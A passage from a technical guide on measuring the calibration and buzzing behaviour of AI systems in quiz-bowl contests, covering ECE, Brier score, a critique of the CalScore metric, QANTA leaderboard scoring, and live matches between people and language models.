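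Tossups cause two further problems for ECE. First, a model's overconfidence on early clues may cancel out its underconfidence on late ones in the same bin, for example if its guesses at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time on early clues and always right on late ones. The tester should therefore calculate ECE separately for early and late clues. Second, neighbouring guesses on one tossup are usually similar, so 16 guesses from four tossups are much weaker evidence than one guess on each of 16 tossups. Margins of error should come from resampling whole tossups, not single guesses. With so few guesses, the figures above only illustrate the arithmetic.

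### CalScore

Sung and colleagues wanted a measure that treats a confident error as worse when people could not yet have corrected it. For each clue, CalScore uses three numbers:

- g, which is +1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong
- c, the model's confidence in that guess
- h, the share of human teams that have already answered correctly

The score for a question is

CalScore = 1 − r(average of (1 − h) × g × c over the clues),

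and the score for a whole set is the average over its questions. CalScore measures error, so lower is better. The function r rescales the average from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1:

r(x) = (σ(x) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

It maps −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 1, and is nearly linear in between. Sung and colleagues use the name model calibration error (MCE) for the same measure without the factor 1 − h.

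They describe 1 − h as the proportion of humans who have not yet answered correctly, but they calculate h as the number of correct human buzzes divided by all human buzzes so far. If one team out of ten has buzzed and was right, h is 1 and the model's guess has no weight, although nine teams have yet to answer. Before the first human buzz, h is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Dividing the number of correct buzzes by the number of teams would make 1 − h the proportion they describe.

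For the invented run, suppose that the human teams follow π(t) on every tossup, so that 1 − h is 0.95, 0.79, 0.59 and 0.39. On tossup 2, the average is

(−0.95 × 0.2 − 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.9) / 4 = −0.05,

which gives a CalScore of 0.53. The confident error at clue 2 outweighs the two right guesses after it. The other three tossups score 0.21, 0.40 and 0.56, and the average for the run is 0.43. The MCE is 0.34.

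No model can reach a CalScore of zero on these tossups. Even a model that gave the right answer with 100% confidence from the first clue would score 0.15, because its credit falls as the number of human answers grows. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a CalScore of 0.5, even though its self-assessment is perfect and its Brier score and ECE are both zero.

### Does CalScore reward honest confidence?

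Sung and colleagues do not check whether a model gets its best CalScore by reporting its true chance of being right. The algebra is short. If a guess has a chance p of being right, g × c equals c with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c.

This expression is largest at c = 1 when p is above 50% and at c = 0 when p is below 50%. At exactly 50%, the reported confidence makes no difference. Reporting c = p is therefore the single best choice only when p is 0 or 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.28 if it reports 70% and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

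CalScore rewards a model for rounding its confidence to 0 or 100%. The human weight does not remove this incentive, because it multiplies the whole expression by the same positive number. With a single prefix, the rescaling r does not remove it either. With several prefixes, r bends the average slightly, but this can change the best report only when p is between about 44% and 56%.

The effect shows up in the invented run if the model replaces every 20% with 0 and every 60% or 90% with 100%, while keeping the same guesses:

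| Measure (lower is better) | Original confidence | Rounded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CalScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| ECE | 0.088 | 0.188 |

Rounding confidence removes the difference between a 60% guess and a 90% guess, which the buzzer needs. The Brier score and ECE get worse, as they should, but CalScore improves.

The "calibration" column on QANTA's leaderboard for bonus questions has the same defect. If a system reports confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, the expected distance between confidence and correctness is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. This is also a straight line in c, so the best report is again 0 or 100%. Squaring the distance, as Brier did, removes the problem.

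An appendix to GRACE proposes another measure, which treats confidence at each clue as the chance of buzzing there if the system hasn't already buzzed. On tossup 2 the model would have a 20% chance of buzzing at clue 1 and a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of buzzing at clue 2. That leaves 8% for the two clues at which its guess was right, so the question scores 0.08. Without an adjustment for human players, this measure favours reporting zero confidence until the last clue, when most guesses are right. The adjusted version is close to expected wins for a system that buzzes at random with those chances. It can reward good timing, but a system would again do best by reporting 0% until it should buzz and 100% then.

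CalScore is still useful for finding individual questions on which a model was confidently wrong before people had answered, which is one of the purposes Sung and colleagues give. It is unreliable for ranking models by how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### GRACE's results for six models

Sung and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows each measure for stated confidence and for token probabilities, with CalScore ranks in brackets.

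| Model | Brier, stated | ECE, stated | CalScore, stated | Brier, token | ECE, token | CalScore, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.588 (1) | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.684 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.604 (2) | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.661 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.719 (3) | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.679 (2) |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.803 (4) | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.921 (6) |
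| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.623 | 0.693 | 0.843 (5) | 0.302 | 0.397 | 0.718 (4) |
| Mistral-7b | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.881 (6) | 0.553 | 0.677 | 0.846 (5) |

GPT-4 ranks first with stated confidence but third with token probabilities, and Llama-2-70b drops from fourth to last. Rankings also depend on the measure. With token probabilities, the small Llama-3.1-8B has the best Brier score of the six models but only the fourth-best CalScore. This is probably because it is less sure of its guesses, which are mostly wrong, and the Brier score rewards that more than CalScore does. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another therefore has to name both the source of confidence and the measure.

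Sung and colleagues point out that CalScore is higher than the Brier score and ECE for most models, and conclude that the older measures underestimate poor calibration. This doesn't follow, because the scales are different. A model can get a CalScore of 0.5 when its guesses are all wrong and it has no confidence in any of them, whereas an ECE of 0.5 means that its confidence and accuracy differ by 50 percentage points on average.

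They also report that CalScore is higher than MCE for every model, and take this to mean that the models do badly compared with people. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, because multiplying by 1 − h shrinks the terms for late clues most, and models are usually right on those clues. The adjustment therefore raises the error of any system that starts out wrong and ends up confidently right, however it compares with people. In the invented run, it raised the error from 0.34 to 0.43.

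One pair of published figures does not fit the formula. For Llama-2-70b with token probabilities, the human adjustment raises the error from 0.825 to 0.921. Even if every team had answered before each of the model's right guesses, the model would have to be right about 18% of the time, with full confidence, to produce a rise this large. With an ECE of 0.829, it can be right at most 17% of the time, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Sung and colleagues may have calculated one of the two columns differently. Anyone who wants to compare a new model with these six should recalculate the scores from the raw guesses.

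CalScore also mixes calibration with knowledge. GPT-4o's score with stated confidence was 0.54 on science and 0.67 on literature. The higher score on literature could mean it judged its own answers less accurately there, or only that it knew less.

### How QANTA 2026 scores a tossup

The QANTA contests have changed their main measure several times. QANTA (2024) judged systems by "Average Expected Buzz", which is based on their confidence values. QANTA (2025) switched to points and said that CalScore had inspired the new score, although the new score depends only on the buzz, not on the confidence value.

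The 2026 leaderboard still uses this points score and calls it "expected score". QANTA compares the system's buzz on each tossup with recorded human buzzes. The system gets +1 for a correct buzz before the human, −0.5 for a wrong buzz before the human and 0 otherwise, and the expected score is the average over all tossups. In the invented run, the model would score (1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125 against the human opponent. Multiplying by 10 gives the usual quiz-bowl points, so Das and Provath's leading entry, which scored 0.238, averaged about 2.4 points per tossup.

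The leaderboard also shows a win rate, the share of questions the system answers correctly before the human does. Das and Provath define win rate as the share of questions on which their system scored more than the other participants' average. The two measures can differ widely, so a reported win rate means little without its definition.

The official *Computer Rules* for 2026 score answers differently. QANTA awards 10 points for committing to a correct answer, plus 3, 2 or 1 for doing so in the first, second or third quarter of the question. Committing correctly at the first possible moment earns 2 more. The rules state no penalty for a wrong commitment. In the invented run, the model would get 12 points for tossup 1 and 10 for tossup 3, an average of 5.5 per question. After its wrong buzz on tossup 2, it would lose only the chance to answer later.

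This scheme rewards waiting more than the leaderboard does. The player in the second section had a 40%, 60%, 85% and 97% chance of being right after the four clues. For a system with the same chances that can commit only once and has no opponent, the expected points are 6.0, 7.2, 9.35 and 9.7. It should therefore wait for the giveaway, whereas the player facing an opponent should have buzzed at clue 3. A system tuned for one score can therefore seem to buzz at the wrong time when judged by the other.

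Neither score uses the stated confidence, although QANTA's *Computer Teams* (2026) announced a calibration score under which "confidence should correlate with accuracy". The *Computer Rules* also announce a "calibrated accuracy" column that rewards committing when right and holding back when uncertain, but they give no formula.

The official ranking also depends on each system's size. QANTA multiplies a system's points by 1 − S/C, where S is the system's size and C is the size limit for its class. In the 500-megabyte class, a 100-megabyte system keeps 80% of its points and a 400-megabyte system keeps 20%. To judge how well a system answered or timed its buzzes, a reader needs the points before this deduction.

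### Which measures to report together

A tester who can publish only one number should choose points per question, along with the payoffs and a description of the opponent. With more room, these measures explain where the points came from:

- buzz precision and buzz frequency, with separate positions for correct and wrong buzzes
- accuracy at every prefix and stable expected wins with an oracle buzzer, to show what the guesser could have earned
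- expected wins with the actual buzzer, to show how much of that it did earn
- the Brier score and ECE for early and late clues, with the source of confidence named
- AUROC at the same prefixes, because a model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right guesses from its wrong ones

The results should also include how often the system buzzes when its guess is right and how often it buzzes when its guess is wrong. CalScore is worth adding for comparison with GRACE, but only alongside the Brier score. If a change to the model improves CalScore but worsens the Brier score, as rounding did in the invented run, it has probably made the model's confidence more extreme without making that confidence a better predictor of whether a guess is right.

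Testers should report the raw record along with all of these measures, using one line per prefix to give the guess, whether it was right, the confidence and the number of words revealed. Another tester can then recalculate every measure here except those that need human buzz times.

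## How to tell an overconfident early buzz from a justified one

At a 2025 tournament for mixed teams of people and computers, a computer player buzzed when the moderator had just begun to describe a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. It answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team immediately asked to mute the computer, which would stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

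One wrong buzz is weak evidence of overconfidence. A calibrated system that always buzzes at 90% confidence still gets one buzz in ten wrong, and some of those errors will come early and look absurd. It would make three or more errors in ten buzzes about 7% of the time, but six or more in twenty, which is the same error rate, only about 1% of the time.

Players have to judge their computer teammates from a few buzzes, while a tester can wait for more before deciding. Gor and colleagues worked out with hindsight when each team should have muted its computer teammates. They found that 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, 73% came too late and 18% came too early.

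### The diagnosis, step by step

Suppose a system with a 90% threshold plays 200 tossups and buzzes on 180 of them.

| Buzz position | Buzzes | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 | 92% | 15 (50%) |
| Second quarter | 50 | 93% | 35 (70%) |
| Third quarter | 60 | 94% | 54 (90%) |
| Last quarter | 40 | 95% | 38 (95%) |

The tester should first compare buzz precision with average confidence at the moment of buzzing, leaving out guesses on which the system did not buzz. Here the system was right on 79% of its buzzes, but its average confidence was 94%, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

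The next step is to split the buzzes by their position in the question. Confidence and precision differ by 15 points overall, but in the first quarter they differ by 42, far more than chance could explain even with only 30 buzzes. In the last quarter they agree.

The tester should then check how many points a buzz can win or lose. A buzz with a 50% chance of being right can be a sensible risk against a strong opponent, but a calibrated system would report 50% confidence when taking it. This system reported 92%, so its early buzzes were overconfident whether or not they gained points.

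At 10 points for a correct buzz and minus 5 for a wrong one, the 30 first-quarter buzzes earned a net 75 points. The tester can check whether waiting would have earned more by looking up the system's stored guesses at later points in each question. If its halfway guess was right on 24 of those 30 tossups, buzzing there would have earned 210 points without an opponent. The early buzzes were then a mistake, unless an opponent would have answered many of the tossups before the halfway point.

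The tester reads the wrong answers last, because a memorable one like "Willy Wonka" can bias their judgment. These answers can still change the verdict, because if several of the 15 wrong answers in the first quarter also fit the clues, the question writers are partly to blame.

### Why buzzing is harder than being calibrated on average

A system buzzes the first time its confidence crosses the threshold. Suppose its guess is wrong at each of the first ten prefixes of a tossup, and its confidence has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each one. The chance that it buzzes wrongly by the tenth prefix is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Guesses at neighbouring prefixes tend to be alike, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

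Confidence estimates fluctuate from prefix to prefix. The first upward fluctuation that is large enough triggers the buzz, and downward ones have no effect, so the buzz rule selects moments when confidence is too high. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most.

A system can therefore be perfectly calibrated on average and still buzz badly. Imagine one that hears 100 tossups in 20 prefixes each and always reports either 10% or 90%:

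- On 40 of the tossups, it reports 90% for a wrong guess at exactly one of the first ten prefixes.
- On 90 of the tossups, it reports 90% for a right guess at each of the last four prefixes.
- Everywhere else it reports 10%, and one in ten of those guesses is right.

Suppose a system plays 100 tossups and makes 400 guesses at 90% confidence, of which 360 are right. Its expected calibration error is zero, because 90% of those guesses are correct. But in 40 of the tossups, its first guess at 90% is wrong, so with an 80% buzz threshold it buzzes wrongly on all 40. If 54 of the other 60 tossups end with the right guess at 90%, it makes 94 buzzes and only 57% of them are correct. The system holds on to right answers until the end of the question, so calibration error, which averages over prefixes, counts each right answer four times and each of these early mistakes once. Buzz accuracy is lower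 because it counts each tossup only once, when confidence first crosses the threshold.

Some confidence estimates do survive this selection. Let c_t be the system's confidence at prefix t, let y_t be 1 if its guess there is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let T be the prefix at which it buzzes. The decision to buzz at t depends only on what the system has seen by then. Suppose c_t is the true chance of being right given all of that information. Among the tossups on which the system buzzes at t, the average of y_t then equals the average of c_t. This holds for every t, so over all buzzes

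average of y_T = average of c_T.

The left side is buzz precision, and the right side is the average confidence at the buzz. With a 90% threshold, such a system gets at most 10% of its buzzes wrong in the long run, however many prefixes it hears.

"Everything seen so far" must include whatever the buzz rule uses. For a plain threshold, that means the position in the question and all the confidence values up to that point. The system in the example fails this requirement because its 90% guesses are never right in the first ten prefixes and always right in the last four.

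### The entry at the top of the 2026 leaderboard

Das and Provath's system for the 2026 contest shows how misleading a threshold can be. It ranked first overall on QANTA's leaderboard with 0.402, the sum of 0.238 for tossups and 0.164 for bonus questions. The leaderboard lists a rival with a higher tossup score, 0.246. The leaderboard ranking did not decide the official prizes, for which QANTA uses a different score and has people review doubtful answers.

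The system buzzed when the model's stated confidence reached 90%. Das and Provath chose this value after trying three thresholds on a small set of practice tossups. The last row gives the official result.

| Threshold | Questions | Buzz precision | Buzz position | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Practice | 25% | 25 | −0.2 |
| 85% | Practice | 75% | 39 | 0.0 |
| 90% | Practice | 100% | 48 | 0.5 |
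| 90% | Official | 72.5% | 60.6 | 0.238 |

The number of practice questions is not reported. All three practice precisions are multiples of 25%, as they would be if each came from four buzzes. A system whose true precision is 72.5% would get all four buzzes right 28% of the time, so the perfect practice result is very weak evidence that the threshold worked. Picking the best of three thresholds on the same few questions makes a lucky result even more likely.

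Das and Provath write that the trends from development "largely transferred" to the contest. They report only one threshold for the official run, which is not enough to confirm a trend, and precision at that threshold was 27.5 points lower than it had been in practice.

Chance is unlikely to explain the official result. Another entry on QANTA's leaderboard has unrounded figures that are exact multiples of 1/240, so the official set probably had 240 tossups. If so, a buzz frequency of 94.2% means about 226 buzzes, and the 72.5% accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. A calibrated system that buzzed only when it was at least 90% confident would be very unlikely to score so low.

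A threshold that varied by position in the question could explain some of the gap. Das and Provath mention "position-aware thresholding" once, when describing how the system developed, but they give a single threshold of 90% in both their description of the buzz rule and their appendix. The QANTA (2025) submission page has no setting for position either, though entrants who upload a complete program can use any rule they like. The threshold was most likely constant. If it did fall later in the question, it would have had to fall a long way to bring the average confidence at the buzz down to 72.5%.

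The payoffs don't explain the errors either, because the system was set to buzz only at 90% confidence. Its buzzes were right 72.5% of the time, so its stated confidence was too high. Those buzzes still gain points on average, since a buzz breaks even at a one-third chance of being right under the leaderboard's scoring.

We can't tell from the published totals how much of the excess comes from buzzing the first time confidence crosses the threshold and how much from confidence that is too high everywhere. Separating the two would require the confidence and correctness at every prefix. The threshold rarely kept the system from buzzing at all, since the model gave a confidence of at least 90% at some point on about 16 of every 17 tossups. Das and Provath acknowledge in their appendix that they treat the model's percentages as signals for decisions, not as formally calibrated probabilities.

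### What the wrong answers look like

The most common early error is to name the right kind of thing but the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted a sample of about 50 wrong guesses that one of their neural networks made after the first sentence. In 28 cases, the guess was the right type of answer, a person, country or place, but the wrong one, such as Albert Einstein for Alan Turing or Iowa for Idaho. The correct answers all had at least 25 training examples, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. The network was forced to guess, though, and a good buzzer would have withheld many of these guesses.

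Das and Provath saw the same pattern in actual buzzes at lower thresholds. Their system confused Frodo with Bilbo, Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby, and Mormonism with Catholicism. They argue that much of quiz bowl's difficulty comes from telling such related answers apart rather than from gaps in knowledge. But each complete clue in a pyramidal tossup fits only one answer, so a player who can't choose between Frodo and Bilbo is missing the fact that the clue tests. The buzz is overconfident because evidence for the book has raised confidence in one of its characters. A tester can check for this by asking the model for its second choice. If Bilbo is usually the runner-up when the model wrongly answers Frodo, a rule that compares the top two candidates may prevent the buzz.

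Isolated numbers and equations caused another group of errors. Das and Provath say the warning they added to the prompt greatly reduced wrong buzzes on science questions, but they publish no before-and-after figures.

Answers of the wrong type are easier to catch. In Sung and colleagues' matches, models answered a tossup on Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* with "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". On another tossup, a model gave a song title when the question asked for a surname. Tossups usually state the answer type early, in phrases like "this opera" or "this country", so a program can check its guess against the type before buzzing. In the sample from Rodriguez and colleagues, 15 of the wrong guesses after the first sentence were of the wrong type, compared with 5 of 36 at the end of the question.

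Some systems buzz before the question gives any real clue. Rodriguez and colleagues show a tossup on the clarinet that begins "This instrument plays the". At that point, their simple threshold buzzer answered "bassoon". A trained buzzer using the same guesser gave the same wrong answer in the second sentence. Another trained buzzer waited until the start of the third sentence, just after the guesser had settled on the clarinet, and still buzzed far earlier than the first human to answer correctly. People who buzzed too early on this question also named the wrong instrument, answering violin, oboe or flute.

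The opening words of a tossup need not identify the answer until the first clue is complete. The "Willy Wonka" buzz came in the middle of a clue, when the text could still have led to many answers. The question gives little support for high confidence that early, even if the guess turns out to be right. If a system is often right on such early buzzes, the tester should suspect that the questions were in its training data.

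### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, but it may have to rise a long way. To cut the chance of a false crossing over ten prefixes from 40% to 5%, the chance at each prefix has to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. A higher threshold also delays correct buzzes. In Das and Provath's practice runs, the average buzz position went from 25 to 48 as the threshold rose from 75% to 90%. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong guesses have lower confidence than right ones. In the 100-tossup example, both have 90%, so a 95% threshold would stop every buzz.

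Another remedy is to require the same guess to stay above the threshold for two prefixes in a row. If each prefix had an independent 5% chance of a false crossing, the chance of two in a row somewhere in ten prefixes would be only about 2%. Real errors are less independent. A system that confuses Frodo with Bilbo may keep doing so for several clues, and two prefixes that differ by three words provide little separate evidence. The rule works better if a new clue must appear between the two guesses.

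Das and Provath offer some support for this remedy. They noticed that guesses with 80% to 85% confidence were often plausible but changed as more clues arrived. The buzzers that Rodriguez and colleagues trained took such changes into account, and they did far better than the threshold buzzer with the same guesser:

| Buzzer | Expected wins | Quiz-bowl score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top score | 1.3% | −9.98 |
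| Standard neural network | 27.2% | −2.31 |
| Recurrent neural network | 30.2% | −1.01 |
| Oracle that waits for a stable right guess | 50.2% | 2.19 |

The trained buzzers had other inputs, so we can't credit all of the improvement to stability. Rodriguez and colleagues used records of individual people's play to simulate games against them. They separated the questions the system could have won from those on which the human answered before the guesser was right. An early buzz on the second group can only lose points. The recurrent network made fewer premature buzzes than the standard network on both groups.

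Recalibrating by position addresses the cause more directly. The tester collects first crossings from a separate set of tossups, measures how often they are right in each part of the question, and replaces the stated confidence with that figure. In the 200-tossup example, a stated confidence of 92% in the first quarter would become about 50%, and the system would usually wait. This method needs a lot of data. With 30 first-quarter buzzes, the true accuracy behind a measured 50% could easily be 35% or 65%, so two or three broad zones are safer than many narrow ones. The correction also changes which guesses cross the threshold first, so the tester has to check the result on fresh tossups.

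Without an opponent, the 100-tossup system earns 340 points under its original rule. Requiring it to hold a guess for two prefixes raises the score to 900, as does ignoring its confidence during the first ten prefixes. The example is ideal for both remedies because its false spikes in confidence are all brief and early. On real tossups, the tester can replay the stored guesses under each rule and compare points against the same opponent. Precision alone is a bad guide because almost any rule that makes a system buzz less will raise it.

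### Waiting too long when right

A system can buzz too early when it is wrong and too late when it is right. Sung and colleagues found this combination in GRACE. At most stages of the question, the models they tested buzzed on less than 45% of their correct guesses, while people in the survey buzzed on more than half of theirs. As more clues appeared, the models became less likely to buzz on a correct guess, while people became more likely to do so.

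Sung and colleagues counted guesses only up to the first buzz on each question, which also affects this comparison. The questions on which a model is most confident drop out early, leaving those on which it is less confident. This could produce some of the decline even if further clues did raise the model's confidence. But the same filter applied to people, and their rate still rose.

Das and Provath's entry seems to have lost points both by buzzing too early and by buzzing too late. It buzzed correctly on about 68% of the official tossups and wrongly on about 26%. Without an opponent, it would have earned 0.55 points per tossup, but it scored 0.238 because QANTA's scoring rule ignores buzzes that come after the human's. Depending on how many of the wrong buzzes came before the human's, between 35% and 54% of the correct ones came early enough to score.

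A late correct buzz isn't always a sign of underconfidence. The system may not have found the answer any sooner, or it may have found it when the evidence made it only 60% likely to be right, in which case waiting was sensible. A tester can check for underconfidence by looking at the guesses the system held back. If those with a stated confidence of 70% to 89% were right 95% of the time, the system's confidence was too low and it waited longer than it needed to.

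This is easiest to correct at the last prefix, because the buzz threshold there can drop to the break-even confidence of one third. A system that still requires 90% confidence misses out on an average of 4 points whenever it is 60% sure and correctly calibrated.

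## Testing machines against people

A wrong or late buzz is easier to judge when people have played the same tossup. If a system answers wrongly during the question's second sentence and several human teams answered correctly at the same point, the clue was fair and the system lacked knowledge or judgement. If no team had buzzed by then, the clue was hard and the system took a risk by buzzing.

Human buzzes also show when a wrong machine answer could go unnoticed. Sung and colleagues argue that people who are still unsure are less likely to recognise and override a confident error. Gor and colleagues offer a little evidence for this from the bonus questions at their 2025 tournaments. Teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two computer teammates and then gave a final answer. When teams started with the right answer, confident ones switched to a wrong suggestion in 1.3% of 632 cases, and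 unsure ones did so in 8.8% of only 34 cases. In an example from QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, teams that had discussed Luxembourg moved towards the computers' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels, although the answer was Luxembourg City.

### Setting up a live match

In the GRACE matches, a moderator read each tossup aloud until a player pressed a physical buzzer or the reading reached the model's precomputed buzz point.

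The organisers split 240 of the 243 tossups into 12 sets of 20, each with the same mix of subjects, and kept three for tiebreakers. Otherwise, one side could win a match because the set had more questions on its best subject. Having 12 sets also let a team play 12 matches without hearing a question twice.

To attract strong players, the organisers advertised on quiz-bowl forums and social media and offered prizes of $150, $100 and $50 at each site. Players who answered a survey afterwards averaged 5.5 years' experience. Experience is only a rough guide to skill, so a tester should also have the human teams play each other and rank them by the results. These games also show how people buzz when no machine is playing.

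A model whose buzz is computed before the match can't adjust to what happens during it. GRACE's published procedure has no rule that makes the model wait for the giveaway after the human team answers wrongly, but a tester who has stored the model's guesses for every prefix of the question can add one.

### Reaction time and adaptation

People need time to recall a name and press a button. Sung and colleagues report no reaction times, but a sample record in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* gives some idea of the delay. A human team correctly answered "Vermeer" just after the words "Many paintings by this artist", which begin the third sentence and contain no clue. The player had probably recognised the previous clue, about a glass ball hanging from a blue ribbon, and buzzed five words later.

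The models in the GRACE matches were also delayed, because they produced a new guess only at the end of each clue, about every 13 words. If the word that settles the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the clue, a model buzzes about six words after it on average. The models may therefore have had no speed advantage.

Either delay can decide a race when both sides buzz on the same clue, but not when one side is several sentences ahead. A tester can query the model after every word, as the organisers of the 2025 tournaments did, and then add a delay equal to the players' typical reaction time. It also helps to count the tossups that people won less than ten words before the model's stored buzz point, since a slightly different delay could have reversed those results.

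People also learn how their opponents play. A team that expects GPT-4 to interrupt with wrong answers can let it lose 5 points, then hear the rest of the question without competition. The model can't adapt to the team because its buzz points are fixed in advance.

Hiding the model's identity slows this learning but doesn't prevent it. At the 2025 tournaments, players knew the computer agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to choose teammates among them. Players tended to come to prefer the agents that buzzed more accurately. The rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.79 at the in-person event and 0.67 online, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but these figures are imprecise because each event had only eight agents. To check for adaptation, a tester can vary the order in which teams meet the models and compare each team's early matches with its later ones.

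### The answers a match hides

A correct buzz ends the tossup, so nobody learns what the slower side would have answered. This also distorts the recorded buzz positions, because a fast machine can make its human opponents look faster than they are. Suppose a human team would answer half the tossups correctly at 40% of the text and the other half at 80%, while the machine always answers correctly at 60%. All the team's recorded buzzes come at 40%, although its average without an opponent would be 60%.

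A tester can easily recover the machine's missing answers from its stored guesses. To get people's missing answers, the tester can ask the slower team to write down an answer privately before the moderator rules on the first one, but this doesn't show when the team would have buzzed. To find that out, some teams have to hear the same tossups without an opponent, though they may then buzz later because nobody is competing with them.

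### Exhibition matches since 2015

The first live matches between people and QANTA's systems were exhibitions, and the results varied widely. In 2015 an early system tied with a team of organisers at a national high school championship and later beat Ken Jennings at the University of Washington. It lost 345 to 145 at the 2016 championship. A redesigned system won 260 to 215 at the 2017 championship, but its human opponents would have won if they had taken three of the tossups it answered correctly.

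People and machines also each won some of the competitions open to other developers. In 2016 a high school team beat a program from the company Studio Ousia, and in 2017 an improved version of the program beat an invited human team. At the end of 2018, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, human teams beat the computers in the first round of a tournament at the University of Maryland.

The programs, opponents and questions changed between events, so these results don't show a trend. A useful comparison needs many matches on the same set of questions.

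### GRACE's live matches

Sung and colleagues report 93 matches from the GRACE competition, involving 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b. A human team played a model in 55 matches, and two human teams played each other in the other 38. The matches took place at MIT, at Berkeley and online.

QANTA's results tables show how many games each model won against people:

| Model | MIT | Berkeley | Online | Total |
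|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 11 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Mistral | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 20 |

The exact numbers are uncertain. The games add up to 56, one more than Sung and colleagues report, and the online human teams' records can account for at most 24 of the 32 online games the table lists for the models. But GPT-4o clearly did best and Mistral worst.

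The best human teams beat the models, while weaker teams often lost to them. If each online team played every other human team once, as the totals suggest, the top two teams won all three of their games against models and the last-placed team lost all three. At MIT, the bottom two teams lost at least five of their six games against models. One exception was an online team that won only two of its seven games against people but all three against models. The tables don't show who played whom, and Mistral was a much easier opponent than GPT-4o.

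Sung and colleagues also divided the human teams into quartiles by total correct buzzes and compared their buzz rates with the models'. The top quartile's rate of correct buzzes peaked in the middle of the question, at more than twice the best model's peak. GPT-4 only briefly exceeded the top human teams' rate, and for most of the question it was below half the human teams. Mistral was far behind all the others.

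This comparison makes the top quartile look better than it is, because teams were chosen for their correct buzzes and then compared on correct buzzes, which favours those that happened to have a good day. The ranking also used totals, although online teams played ten games each and the Berkeley teams only four, so a team could reach the top quartile partly by playing more. Ranking teams by the share of games they won against other people would avoid both problems.

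GPT-4 and GPT-4o made substantially more wrong buzzes than the human teams. The models were most overconfident early in the question, when they had little information, and GPT-4 was more overconfident than the others. Some models buzzed before the moderator had read any substantial clue, which no human player did. These error rates depend on both the models and the buzz thresholds that the organisers chose.

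### Differences by subject, and what players noticed

Sung and colleagues compared performance across subjects using the ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes. People did best on literature, which was the weakest or second-weakest subject for every model. All the models did relatively well on science. GPT-4o was much stronger in science, social science and the arts than in other subjects.

The human lead in literature may partly reflect who took part. In the survey, 52% of players named literature as a speciality, compared with 39% for the sciences and 22% for history. These percentages are consistent with only 23 respondents. A different group of players could have been strongest in another subject, so testers should record specialities and, if possible, balance them across teams.

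In every subject, GPT-4 had a worse ratio than people and GPT-4o had a slightly better one. Sung and colleagues conclude that models generally buzz wrongly more often than people and correctly less often, but GPT-4o's ratio fits badly with this. If it made more wrong buzzes than people and still had a better ratio, it must have made more correct buzzes too. Their conclusion therefore doesn't hold for GPT-4o against a typical human team, unless the two comparisons averaged the human teams differently. GPT-4o also won 14 of its 18 games, which suggests that it was the stronger player in most of them.

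Players' comments match the buzz data for the other two models. Several called GPT-4 "too aggressive", while Mistral seemed much weaker and often buzzed late. One player thought the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. Others noticed that the models tended to buzz on concrete clues and had trouble with clues that needed several steps of reasoning. Players also found the models' wrong answers less reasonable than human ones, with some models inventing schools of philosophy.

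Players' comments about a model's errors help a tester decide which ones to examine, but they are weak evidence of how common those errors are. Players remember absurd interruptions better than ordinary ones, and they see the model's answer only when it buzzed first or their team answered wrongly.

### Mixed teams in 2025

In June 2025, QANTA put people and computers on the same teams. Gor and colleagues, who published the results in May 2026, describe 24 matches at one in-person and one online tournament. The 23 players formed nine teams and averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience. They played with 16 computer agents. Developers had built these for an open competition, using models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On their own, the agents answered 30% to 80% of the questions correctly.

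Each team had up to three people and two agents. Any of them could buzz on a tossup, so an overconfident agent could lock out its human teammates.

People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the agents on 29.4%, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. If the 387 recorded tossup responses were split evenly between people and agents, the margin of error on this gap would be about plus or minus 9 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the matches reused the same 140 tossups and each player or agent contributed many buzzes. The gap is therefore not reliable evidence that people buzz more accurately than the agents.

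The questions also favoured the human players, because writers had built several sets around known weaknesses of AI systems. On a tossup about Clara Schumann, QANTA reports that people were often cautious and waited, while agents confidently answered "Franz Liszt" or "Frederic Chopin". A question about a rapper deliberately included clues pointing towards other people, such as Nas and Kanye West, though strong players could still work out the answer. As with GRACE, the agents' error rate on such questions doesn't apply to ordinary tossups.

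### What muting gained

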